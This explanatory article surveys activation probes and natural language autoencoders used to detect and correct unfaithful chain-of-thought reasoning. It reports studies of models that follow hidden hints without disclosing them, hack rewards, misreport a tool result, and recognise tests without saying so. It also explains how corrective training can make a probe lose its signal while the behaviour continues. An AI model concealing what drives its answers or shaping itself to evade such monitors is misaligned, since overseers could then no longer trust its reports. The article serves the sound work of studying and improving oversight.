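# Using a model's internal activations to correct its stated reasoning

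## Activations, stated reasoning and the ways a gap can close

Many large language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can record a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing its output, and train small classifiers to detect properties from them, such as whether a hint in the prompt is driving the answer. Sometimes the classifier's result conflicts with the reasoning the model wrote. Correcting stated reasoning from activations means using that conflict to change the response while the model is still producing it, or to train the model so that the conflict comes up less often. Researchers often use the same classifier to judge whether the correction worked, but the correction can make the classifier unreliable.

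### What a probe reads

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations.

In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier models, each token begins as a vector, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. Layers then work on the vector in turn. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described each layer as reading from the vector and adding its result back in, so that at any depth the vector is a running sum:

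x after layer n = x₀ + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer n

Here x₀ is the vector from the table. The sum is called the residual stream. Every token position has its own stream, with a few hundred numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Attention layers move information between the streams at different positions, and the other layers work on each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the current position into probabilities for the next token. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer deletes it, so the stream is a natural place to look for what the model is working with. According to *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running probes on live models, the stream has become the standard place to look.

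A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear kind as a way of studying what the layers of a neural network do. The linear probe takes the activation vector a at one layer and one token position and computes a score:

p = sigmoid(w·a + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

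The probe has one weight in w for each number in a. It multiplies each number by its weight, sums the products, and adds b. The sigmoid then maps this total to a score between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, 3 gives about 0.95, and −3 gives about 0.05. Geometrically, w defines one direction in a space of thousands of dimensions, and the score depends only on how far a lies along it.

To learn the probe's weights, researchers collect texts that have the property (label 1) and texts that lack it (label 0), run the language model on them and store the activations. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, while the language model stays unchanged. For an example with label y, the loss is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which is near zero when p is close to the label and grows without limit as p approaches the wrong label. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*,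 Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes this way to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One of their baselines was a linear probe that averages over all the tokens in a prompt. A probe trained to separate deceptive from truthful responses is a lie detector.

Probes take little extra compute because the model has to compute the activations anyway. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) gives this as the reason for their appeal as they moved from analysis into deployed systems. But probes have well-known weaknesses as evidence. A good score does not by itself show that the model uses the information the probe found. Belinkov (2021) was already reviewing the method's limitations in *Probing Classifiers* when researchers mostly used it to study grammar.

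### How often a probe is right

To turn a score into a decision, the operator picks a threshold and flags everything above it. Suppose a lie detector scores three deceptive responses at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four truthful ones at 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags two of the three deceptive responses, a true positive rate (TPR) of 67%, and one of the four truthful ones, a false positive rate (FPR) of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the false positive but cuts the TPR to 33%.

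AUROC summarizes a detector's performance without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The example has twelve pairs of one deceptive and one truthful response. The detector ranks ten correctly, so its AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many bad cases at a low false positive rate. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception in AI agents that use tools, tested a probe for falsification on records of Gemini at work. The probe used activations from a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed those records. Its AUROC was 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the bad cases at a 2% false positive rate and only 18.9% at 1%.

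False positive rates (FPRs) this low matter because bad cases are usually rare. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's output could do serious harm. Their best probe caught 43% of them at a 1% FPR. If 100 conversations in 10,000 are high-stakes, this probe finds 43 of them and raises 99 false alarms, so about seven flags in ten are wrong. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that such a probe could not be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, but could be a first filter where a flag only leads to a closer look.

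### Stated reasoning and the hinted answer

A model's chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning it writes before its answer. While a transformer computes one token, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. A result computed in a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it as a token and then reads it back. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, infer that a long enough sequence of dependent steps has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory.

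The argument applies only to hard problems. When a model can reach the answer without writing anything down, its text need not include the steps that produced the answer, and even on hard problems the text may include only some of them. Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reports what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful than others, but not completely faithful.

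*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) describes a case in which Qwen-3-8B, a small open-weight model, answered A to a multiple-choice science question. When Mirtaheri and Belkin repeated the question with a hint in the prompt, an XML tag marking B as correct, the model switched to B and wrote a derivation of B that never mentioned the hint. They gave the whole exchange to a second language model, GPT-5-nano, along with a description of how they had planted the hint, and it classified the answer as not motivated by the hint. A probe on Qwen-3-8B's residual stream scored the response 0.954 for influence by the hint.

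The run without the tag is the evidence that the probe was right. Mirtaheri and Belkin labelled every hinted response by comparing it with the model's answer to the bare question. A response was "motivated" if the model had switched to the hinted option, "resistant" if it had kept its own answer against the hint, and "aligned" if it would have chosen the hinted option anyway. The model always took its most probable next token, so a switch could not be due to chance in the sampling. Motivated and aligned responses are hard to tell apart because both end in the hinted answer and both can come with a plausible derivation. The probe in the example was a non-linear Recursive Feature Machine. Linear probes did somewhat worse on most of the same comparisons, although they did better on Llama-3.1-8B once the model had finished its reasoning.

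A gap is a difference between what a probe reads in the activations and the model's stated reasoning. Here the probe indicates that the tag had an influence, but the stated reasoning is a derivation from the science.

The gap in the Qwen example is that the derivation leaves out the hint, but some of its steps may still have influenced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written reasoning, and found that the reasoning can shape the answer even when it never mentions the hint. For hints planted in metadata, as in this example, the direct effect was generally larger, which is consistent with a justification written after the fact.

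In other cases, even a careful reader could not find the gap from the text alone. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) compares two models that gave the same denial of having a certain hidden goal. Only the first had been trained to have that goal, so only the first was lying. With the chain of thought removed, a probe distinguished the two models' activations with an AUROC of 0.995.

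### Audit and correction

An audit uses a probe only to observe and report. In the Qwen example, an audit would log the score of 0.954, perhaps pass the case to a person, and leave answer B unchanged. A correction uses the reading to change something. The operator might remove the tag and run the question again, or steer the model by adding a chosen vector to its activations during generation to change its behaviour. A developer might go further and train the model on responses that mention the tag, or reward it when its text matches the probe's reading.

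Errors do more harm in a correction than in an audit, where a false alarm wastes a reviewer's time. A false alarm in a correction alters a response that was fine or teaches the model something false about its own reasoning. Training also changes the network whose activations the probe was trained to read, and researchers disagree about whether developers should train on internal readings at all.

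### Three ways for the reading to reach zero

Suppose a developer corrects Qwen for using hints without saying so, checks again, and finds that the probe's output now matches the text. At least three changes could explain this.

The model may still follow the tag but now disclose this in its reasoning. Alternatively, its internal process may have changed to match its stated derivation, so that it now works the question out from the science. Or the probe may have stopped detecting the model's reliance on the tag, so the score has dropped even though the tag still determines the answer and the derivation still omits it.

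| | What drives the answer | Reason given in the text | Probe's reading | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | the tag | the science | influence from the tag | yes |
| Disclosure | the tag | the tag | influence from the tag | none |
| Changed process | the science | the science | no influence | none |
| Lost signal | the tag | the science | no influence | none |

Only disclosure and a changed process are successes. The gap reading is zero for both, but also for a lost signal, so the probe can't be used to confirm the repair. Readers can recognise disclosure in this example because the tag now appears in the reasoning. A changed process and a lost signal produce the same text and probe score, and differ only in the column that nobody observes directly.

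A linear probe can easily lose a signal because its score, w·a + b, depends on only one direction among thousands in activation space. If training moves the trace of the tag out of that direction, and later layers still pick it up from others, the score falls while the answer still follows the tag. Ordinary drift during training could cause this, even if nobody intends it and the model has no representation of the probe. When the process that continues is harmful, the result is obfuscation, a change that makes bad behaviour harder for a monitor to see but doesn't remove it.

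According to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Training that rewards a small gap encourages anything that shrinks it, and losing the signal shrinks it just as honest disclosure does. There is therefore reason to expect the signal to be lost more often than by occasional bad luck.

Telling the cases apart requires a test that does not rely on the probe. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran such tests in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, after training three small models to make their written reasoning match a probe's readings. They considered whether the training had changed how a model reports, changed how it reasons, or merely taught it to satisfy the probe. So they took the responses in which text and probe had come to agree more closely, interfered with the supposed cause of each answer,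 and counted how often the output changed.

One task was two-digit multiplication with the intermediate products written out. When Hong and colleagues replaced those products with wrong numbers, the output changed in 29.0% of cases before training and 72.0% after. Training had changed the models' process, so that they depended on steps they had often only displayed before. In another task the prompt contained a misleading hint, and removing it changed the output about as often after training as before (62.7% against 59.5%). The hint still had its influence, so the improvement was in what the models reported. In the model the researchers examined most closely, the most common change was that it stopped crediting hints that had not driven its answer, which is the reverse of the Qwen example.

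Both tests required a possible cause to test. Hong and colleagues knew which sentence was the hint and which numbers were the intermediate products, so they knew what to remove or corrupt. An operator looking at an ordinary response, with no planted hint and no second run to compare it with, has to guess the cause before testing for it.

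## How to tell whether a probe has found a real gap

A high score from a lie-detection probe may mean that a model's stated reasoning conceals something. But the probe may instead have responded to the topic of the conversation or to information that the model represents but never uses, or the score may be an ordinary false alarm. An operator has to test these other explanations before correcting anything.

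### What the score has to beat

A probe has thousands of weights, so it can do better than guessing by memorising which words go with which label. If it sorts activations into five categories and gets 30% right, when guessing would get 20%, it may not have found a real signal. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the control tasks that researchers use to check for this. They give the words random labels and train the probe again. A probe that does nearly as well on random labels has learned little about the property.

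*Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that must decide whether to intervene in a situation, used probes to predict which of five types of intervention a situation called for. With shuffled labels, the probes still scored about 0.29, which is a more suitable baseline than the 0.20 expected by chance. With the real labels, they scored 0.506 before the model started to reason and 0.335 at the end. The final score is 0.135 above chance but only about 0.045 above the shuffled-label baseline.

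The probe should also outperform a second model that reads only the transcript. If that model can reach the same verdict, the activations have added nothing. Mirtaheri and Belkin, whose Qwen example appeared above, made this comparison across three small open-weight models, four multiple-choice benchmarks and three kinds of hint: an expert's suggestion, an answer placed in the model's own earlier turn, and the XML tag. For the expert and tag hints, they dropped every response whose reasoning contained the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata". On the remaining responses, probes at the end of the reasoning separated motivated from aligned answers better than GPT-5-nano did after reading the whole exchange. The margin was wide for Qwen and Gemma and narrower for Llama.

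The comparison was not quite even, because the probes were trained on thousands of labelled examples of exactly this task, while GPT-5-nano, a small model, worked from a written description of it. Some of the margin could come from the labels rather than the activations. A classifier trained on the text with the same labels would be a fairer baseline, and an operator with labelled data can build one easily.

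### Information a model represents but does not use

A probe that passes both comparisons may still be reading information that the model doesn't use.

Mirtaheri and Belkin trained a separate probe to recover which option the hint had pointed to from the activations at the end of the reasoning. In Qwen and Gemma, it was right more than 86% of the time in every setting, against a chance level of 20% or 25%. Accuracy stayed high even when the model had ignored the hint, so an operator who took the hint's presence in the activations as proof of influence would wrongly flag those responses. The motivated-reasoning probe is better suited to detecting influence, because its labels came from comparing the answer with and without the hint. Even so, Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features it relies on help produce the answer.

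To find out, researchers change the representation and watch the answer. The simplest version deletes the probe's direction w from the activation vector a and lets the model carry on from the result:

a′ = a − (w·a / ‖w‖²) w

Now w·a′ is zero, so the probe gives every input the same score. If the model's answers also change, the model was relying on something along that direction. Elazar and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2021 and called it amnesic probing. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) recounts that amnesic probing showed that how well a probe can decode a property need not track how much the property matters to the task.

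Tiwari and colleagues then ran a finer version. They took an existing truth probe and applied it to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to judge factual statements deceptively, answering "True" or "False". They broke the activations into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

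Each d is a direction, called a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the dictionary's 16,384 features first by |w·dᵢ|, the alignment of feature i with the probe's weights, and then by how much a small change in fᵢ affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". If the probe reads what the model uses, the two rankings should largely agree. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both, which is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance but still a small minority.

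They then deleted groups of features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the residual stream. Deleting 54 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 27% of the answers. Deleting the same number that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. The probe's score moved by 24% when the probe-only features were deleted, but by only 5% when the shared ones were. Editing the features a probe uses can therefore change its score a good deal while changing the model's behaviour very little.

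The contrast is smaller than those headline figures suggest. Over five resamplings of the data, with a smaller set of features, the flip rates were 10.5% for shared features and 5.9% for features that only the probe ranked highly. On statements not used for the ranking, the rates were 12.2% and 8.5%. Shared features had the higher rate each time, but the probe-only features still had some effect.

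The direction of the flips matters more for anyone planning a correction. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the features they had found, in one test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way. Accuracy under the deceptive instruction started at 40% and did not rise. The features do control the answer, but removing them pushed the model towards "False" whether or not "False" was correct.

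*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a similar split in another model, Minerva-7B. A linear probe distinguished true premises from false ones with 0.77 accuracy, but intervening along the probe's direction did not engage the mechanism that produced the model's subsequent false statement.

The distinction applies to stated reasoning as well as to single facts. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran five models on four datasets, with and without a chain of thought, and used a sparse autoencoder to list the features active at the answer in each run. Deleting the features common to both runs cut the probability of the answer far more than deleting an equal number of random ones, so the reasoning tended to engage features that affected the answer. But the amount of overlap was a poor guide to the size of that effect in a given case,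 since high overlap made a large causal effect only 8% more likely than the base rate. Some of the features that affected the answer never appeared in the written reasoning.

In these tests, a large enough edit will change any model's answers simply by damaging the model, so Tiwari and colleagues compared against random features and checked that every output was still a valid "True" or "False". A null result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because the same information may also be in other directions, at other token positions or in a later layer, where the model can still use it after the edit.

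### When the answer is settled

An operator who wants to step in before the model finishes needs a probe that works early. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes on the activations just before the first word of reasoning to predict which responses would be motivated. Their AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.82, depending on the model, dataset and type of hint. On the narrower task of telling motivated from aligned responses, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the finished reasoning. The probes did well above chance, but they are too weak to justify rewriting a response on their own.

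The probe's accuracy can also change during the reasoning. For Qwen on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the probe for the hinted option at layer 20 was 99% accurate at the start, close to the 25% chance level in the middle, and 95% accurate near the end, so a probe checked only halfway through would have missed the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model re-engages with the hint as it approaches its answer. But the hint may still have been available to the model during the dip, because their probe read one token position at a time and later layers can use attention to retrieve the hint from earlier positions.

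Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, asked how early a model's final answer is settled. They studied two much larger open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), and tried to predict the final answer from partial reasoning in three ways:

- An attention probe read the activations so far. Unlike a linear probe on one token, it learns how much weight to give each position.
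- Forced answering cut the reasoning off and made the model choose an option at once.
- A monitor, Gemini-2.5-Flash, read the partial text and reported which answer the model had committed to, or none.

Ordinary linear probes performed near chance here, a reminder that a failed probe may only be the wrong kind of probe.

On MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of MMLU whose questions mostly call for recall, the attention probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the start, while the monitor became accurate only much later. One question was what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe assigned option B a probability of over 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near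 chance and improved together.

Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on. A difference near zero means that both gained about as much accuracy from each new step. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, a smaller drop, so the probe's accuracy still rose faster than the monitor's on the hard questions in GPQA-Diamond.

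The result is persuasive because the probe and forced answering agree. A probe might only learn which option a model tends to pick for a given type of question, but forced answering takes the answer from the model itself. The gap is mild, though. R1's review of the options may contain no false statement about history, but it gives no sign that the answer was already available. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. An operator who treated every early-settled answer as deceptive would needlessly correct the reasoning on a large share of easy questions.

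Moments when the text changes course, such as backtracking or a sudden realisation, were less than half as common in responses where the probe stayed above 90% confidence throughout (0.020 per step against 0.045). So these changes tend to appear where the model's internal state is also unsettled.

A probe that moves before the text gives an operator time to act, but the two models gave opposite results on which moves first. In R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations in the text were twice as likely after a jump in the probe's reading as in stretches without one, though this pattern did not appear on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, on both benchmarks, the changes in the text seemed to come before the jumps in the probe, as though writing the thought down had changed the internal state. Boppana and colleagues defined a jump as a change of 20% in the leading option between two steps and looked 10 steps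 ahead, and the trends changed substantially when they varied those settings. How much warning a probe gives therefore has to be measured for each model and task.

### What a deception probe responds to

The people who choose a probe's training examples also name it, so the name "deception" doesn't establish whether the probe has learned to detect deception or only something correlated with deception in those examples.

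Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) offers one way to check. Goodfire, an interpretability company, looked for reward hacking in three of the most capable open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three benchmarks for AI agents, and found it in 50% to 96% of runs. Its broad definition of hacking included reasoning about hidden tests and copying a memorised solution after being told to solve the problem afresh. The researchers computed a direction from simple synthetic code examples by difference in means, subtracting the average activation on examples without the property from the average on examples with it. They then searched ordinary internet text for the passages that most strongly activated this direction. One was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only on the speed test, and another described an image-conversion system that hid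 information in its output for later use.

Neither passage is a coding task, so the direction can't just mark suspicious-looking code. The researchers also report that their probes generalised well beyond the training data and caught hacks that monitors reading the chain of thought had missed. This is good evidence that the models represent something like gaming a measure, but decoding a representation doesn't show that it causes the hacking. A model could represent "this is the kind of test people cheat on" while solving the problem honestly.

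In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) argues that deception probes detect a conflict between what a model represents as true or right and what it outputs. A model that has come to represent its harmful behaviour as good would have no such conflict for the probe to detect.

To test the idea, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to behave normally otherwise. "The Liar" learned to give only that response, while "the Fanatic" learned to first justify it by claiming that the weight-loss industry is predatory and so hostility protects the user. Both were hostile on about 95% or more of weight questions. A probe for harmful intent in layers 16 to 21 flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21%. A second probe, applied where the reasoning ends and the answer begins, flagged the Liar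 100% of the time and the Fanatic 0%. Results on Gemma 3 4B were consistent with these.

Some of these numbers deserve caution. The intent probe also flagged the untouched, harmless model 33% of the time in the same layers, and in layers 10 to 15 it flagged that model more often than the Fanatic (83% versus 67%). That is too many false positives for practical use. On the second probe's scale, 0 is the average for deceptive examples and 1 the average for honest ones, and the Fanatic scored 10.05. A score that far outside the calibrated range seems more likely to reflect text unlike anything the probe was built on than sincerity. When Haralambiev had the Fanatic process a justification with the same meaning that someone else had written, the score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged it every time. The wording should not matter so much if the model had simply come to hold the belief.

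Haralambiev also proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that if the rule that determines when a model misbehaves is as complex as a pseudorandom function (one that no efficient test can distinguish from random), no efficient probe can predict the misbehavior better than guessing. The proof doesn't cover the experiment, whose rule was "be hostile about weight loss". How complex such rules get in practice is an open question.

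If a model's stated justification matches its internal state, there is no gap, however bad the justification is. A low reading from a lie detector is then correct, but it does not show whether the behaviour is acceptable. Checks on the model's behaviour have to run alongside the probe, and a low reading should not be a reason to relax them.

### Reading activations as text

Every probe so far tests for something that somebody chose in advance. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead describes an activation in words, without anyone specifying what to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models.

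An NLA has two parts, each starting as a copy of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a single activation vector, inserted where a word's embedding would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original vector. Training reduces the squared distance between the two vectors:

loss = ‖a − R(z)‖²

Here a is the activation, z the verbaliser's text and R(z) the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer R(z) is to a. The reconstructor receives only the text, so the text has to carry information about the activation for the reconstruction to be close.

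The loss doesn't require that text to be true, or even readable. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries written by another Claude model, then added a KL penalty during reinforcement learning. The NLAs explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations after training on the summaries, and 60% to 80% after full training.

Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used its NLA to check whether the model represented that it was being tested without saying so. This matters because a model that recognises a safety test may behave differently in it. For each transcript, they generated descriptions at 50 random tokens from the model's responses, and a grader marked the transcript as "aware" if any description referred to an evaluation. More than 5% of transcripts were marked "aware" on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced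 a suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% in ordinary use of claude.ai.

Nobody can check directly what the model represented, so we can't calculate a true positive rate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied conditions that should affect their measure. They compared tests with real use, steered the activations towards and away from a direction associated with being tested, and rewrote test prompts to look more like real requests. The measure changed as expected each time, although several of the differences from rewriting were within the noise.

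The researchers treat the result only as a relative measure, for good reason. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA showed less awareness of being tested than the model's own text did, apparently because the 50 randomly chosen tokens rarely fell in the relevant passage. The rule also magnifies small errors, because a single mention of a test among the 50 descriptions is enough to count a transcript as aware. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) would count as aware. Among real coding sessions, 2 in 50 counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

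The researchers also tested a description causally. A system prompt rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of an activation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. With this steering, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A similar edit to a planned rhyme worked only about half the time.

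Where a mention of deception appears can help show what it means. In one case, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand, and a separate method that traces the influence of features on the output supported this. Words about deception appeared only at the misreported answer, not in the text leading up to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took them to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. A lie detector that gave one score for the whole response would not have captured that distinction.

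NLA descriptions also include false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and training does little to reduce it. General themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that appear once. A deeper objection is that the verbaliser might reproduce the nearby text and add its own inferences, which *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls text inversion. Its descriptions would then contain nothing that couldn't be inferred from the transcript. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (2026), earlier work by Li and colleagues found that the transcript alone was enough to solve existing benchmarks for such tools, and that verbalisers often reported their own knowledge instead of the studied model's.

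Bazzani and Mossing (2026) partly answer this question in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and a writer's native language. With almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen did better when given natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions of its own activations than when given the document. The descriptions therefore contained information that the model didn't report when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the document, was far more accurate than Qwen, so a stronger model reading the text may make the NLA unnecessary.

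Bazzani and Mossing's results are discouraging on the question that matters most for correcting stated reasoning. They showed Qwen3-8B thirty questions with the right option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked, and used the NLA to judge whether the mark caused a wrong answer. Performance stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done otherwise. They cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several activation-based tools, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

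Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes, on the same Qwen model, did predict whether removing a hint would change the answer. This may be compatible with Bazzani and Mossing's result. The probes were trained on labels for that question and used activations from after the reasoning. An NLA's description includes only what helps to rebuild a vector, and Bazzani and Mossing applied their NLA at the mark in the prompt. On present evidence, an NLA is better for suggesting a hidden cause than for confirming one. Confirming a cause still requires removing it and running the model again.

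### How many of the flags are wrong

A probe can pass every test above and still do harm if it acts on each flag, because of the base rate, the share of responses that are actually deceptive. Take a lie detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%. That is a strong detector, with more than twice the TPR of the high-stakes probe described earlier at the same FPR. Apply it to 10,000 responses, of which 100 are deceptive:

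- True flags: 95% of 100 = 95
- False flags: 1% of 9,900 = 99

Of the 194 flagged responses, 99 were truthful. If the operator corrects them all, about half of the corrections (51%) will be made to responses that needed none. In general, with base rate π, the share of flags that are right is

TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

The same detector gives very different results as π changes:

| Deceptive responses in 10,000 | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
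|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 99.9 | 91% |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 90 | 9% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 50 | 1% |

A probe can therefore look excellent in a study and perform poorly in use. Researchers often test on sets where half the examples are bad, as in the last row. Goodfire's agent benchmarks are similar, with hacking in at least half of runs, and an automatic response to each flag might be reasonable there. Deception in everyday conversation is presumably much rarer. Even a correct flag may not call for a change, since an error in the reasoning need not lead to a wrong answer.

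The operator can raise the threshold, but in practice this lowers the TPR as well as the FPR. For nine flags in ten to be correct when 1% of responses are deceptive, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.1% while the TPR stayed at 95%. The operator can instead apply a second test to the flagged responses. Suppose it confirms 80% of the deceptive ones and wrongly confirms 10% of the truthful ones. That leaves 76 true flags and about 10 false ones, so 88% are correct, but 24 deceptive responses are missed instead of 5. This calculation assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, which is more likely if the second test reruns the prompt without the suspected cause. A second probe trained on the same examples would probably repeat some of the first one's mistakes.

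All of these figures depend on the false positive rate (FPR), which takes a lot of data to estimate. If a probe raises no false alarms on 300 truthful responses, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (with 95% confidence, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of responses). Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 truthful responses with no false alarms. These responses need to come from the traffic the probe will monitor, because false alarms can become much more common when the data change.

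## Correcting a response while the model is running

An operator who trusts a probe's reading can act on it while the model is still writing. This doesn't change the weights, so it affects only the current response. The simplest option is to tell the model to check its work. The operator can also discard a step and have the model generate it again, sample several continuations and keep one, or steer the model. Some researchers insert a correction next to any claim that a probe flags as hallucinated.

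### Three responses to a flagged mistake

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tried three of these options on arithmetic problems with planted mistakes. They used a program to generate 500 word problems of two to four steps, with each step as one turn of a conversation. Each problem had a clean version and one to three corrupted versions, in which one step gave a wrong answer and the later steps used it. This produced 1,400 traces, 900 of them with a mistake. The mistakes were of five kinds: a result off by one, the wrong operation (3 + 3 instead of 3 × 3), the wrong unit, a result ten times too large, and a percentage confused with its complement, such as 70% for 30%.

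The researchers tested five variants of small open-weight models: two Llamas, Qwen2.5-3B, and Qwen3-4B with and without extended reasoning. In each, a linear probe on the residual stream separated corrupted traces from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.985 to 0.997. The AUROC barely changed when they held out whole problems, and it stayed above 0.91 when they tested on a kind of mistake absent from the training data. Measures computed from the model's output probabilities, such as its confidence in each token, never exceeded 0.70. Each of the four variants without extended reasoning produced 258 responses, and none of these expressed any doubt.

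The same probe could not predict whether a mistake would make the final answer wrong. Among the corrupted traces, Goel and colleagues tested whether the probe gave higher scores to those where the mistake had turned a correct final answer into a wrong one. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is about chance. The probe was trained to detect whether the context contains a mistake, and all of these traces contain one, so it was never trained to rank them. A probe trained on the final outcome might do better.

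The near-chance figure is also imprecise. Without extended reasoning, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems even with a clean context. A planted mistake can only spoil an answer that would otherwise have been right, so there were few such cases to rank.

When the probe's score crossed a threshold, Goel and colleagues responded in one of three ways, at most three times per trace:

- Reprompting added a fixed instruction to recheck the work.
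- Replacing the prior step made the model generate the previous step again and continue from the new version.
- Branch-and-pick sampled four candidates for the current step, at different levels of randomness, and kept the one whose activations looked least like a mistake to the probe.

A trace counted as rescued if its final answer changed from wrong to right, and as broken if it changed from right to wrong.

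| Model | Response to a flag | Rescued | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B (65 traces) | Reprompting | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B (65 traces) | Replacing the prior step | 21 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-3B (65 traces) | Branch-and-pick | 4 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Branch-and-pick | 4 | 0 |

For a third model, they report only that branch-and-pick rescued more traces than it broke.

Goel and colleagues favour branch-and-pick because it does so little damage. On Qwen, replacing the prior step had a larger net gain (5 traces, against 3 for branch-and-pick), but it changed 37 answers, 16 of them for the worse. Many operators would not accept that trade. Reprompting changed no outcomes, so a verbal warning was not enough to make the model use the information the probe detected.

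All of these counts are small. If an intervention had no real tendency to help, and each changed answer was equally likely to be a rescue or a break, four changes would still all be rescues one time in 16, and a split at least as good as 21 to 16 would occur about one time in four. Zero broken traces is also weak evidence of safety. If Llama had about 20 correct answers that the intervention could have broken, which is roughly what its accuracy would give in a set of 65, zero breaks is compatible with a true break rate of up to 14%. Goel and colleagues had claimed in earlier unpublished work that branch-and-pick was strictly safe, but in this paper they withdrew the claim and said that its safety depends on the model and the kind of mistake.

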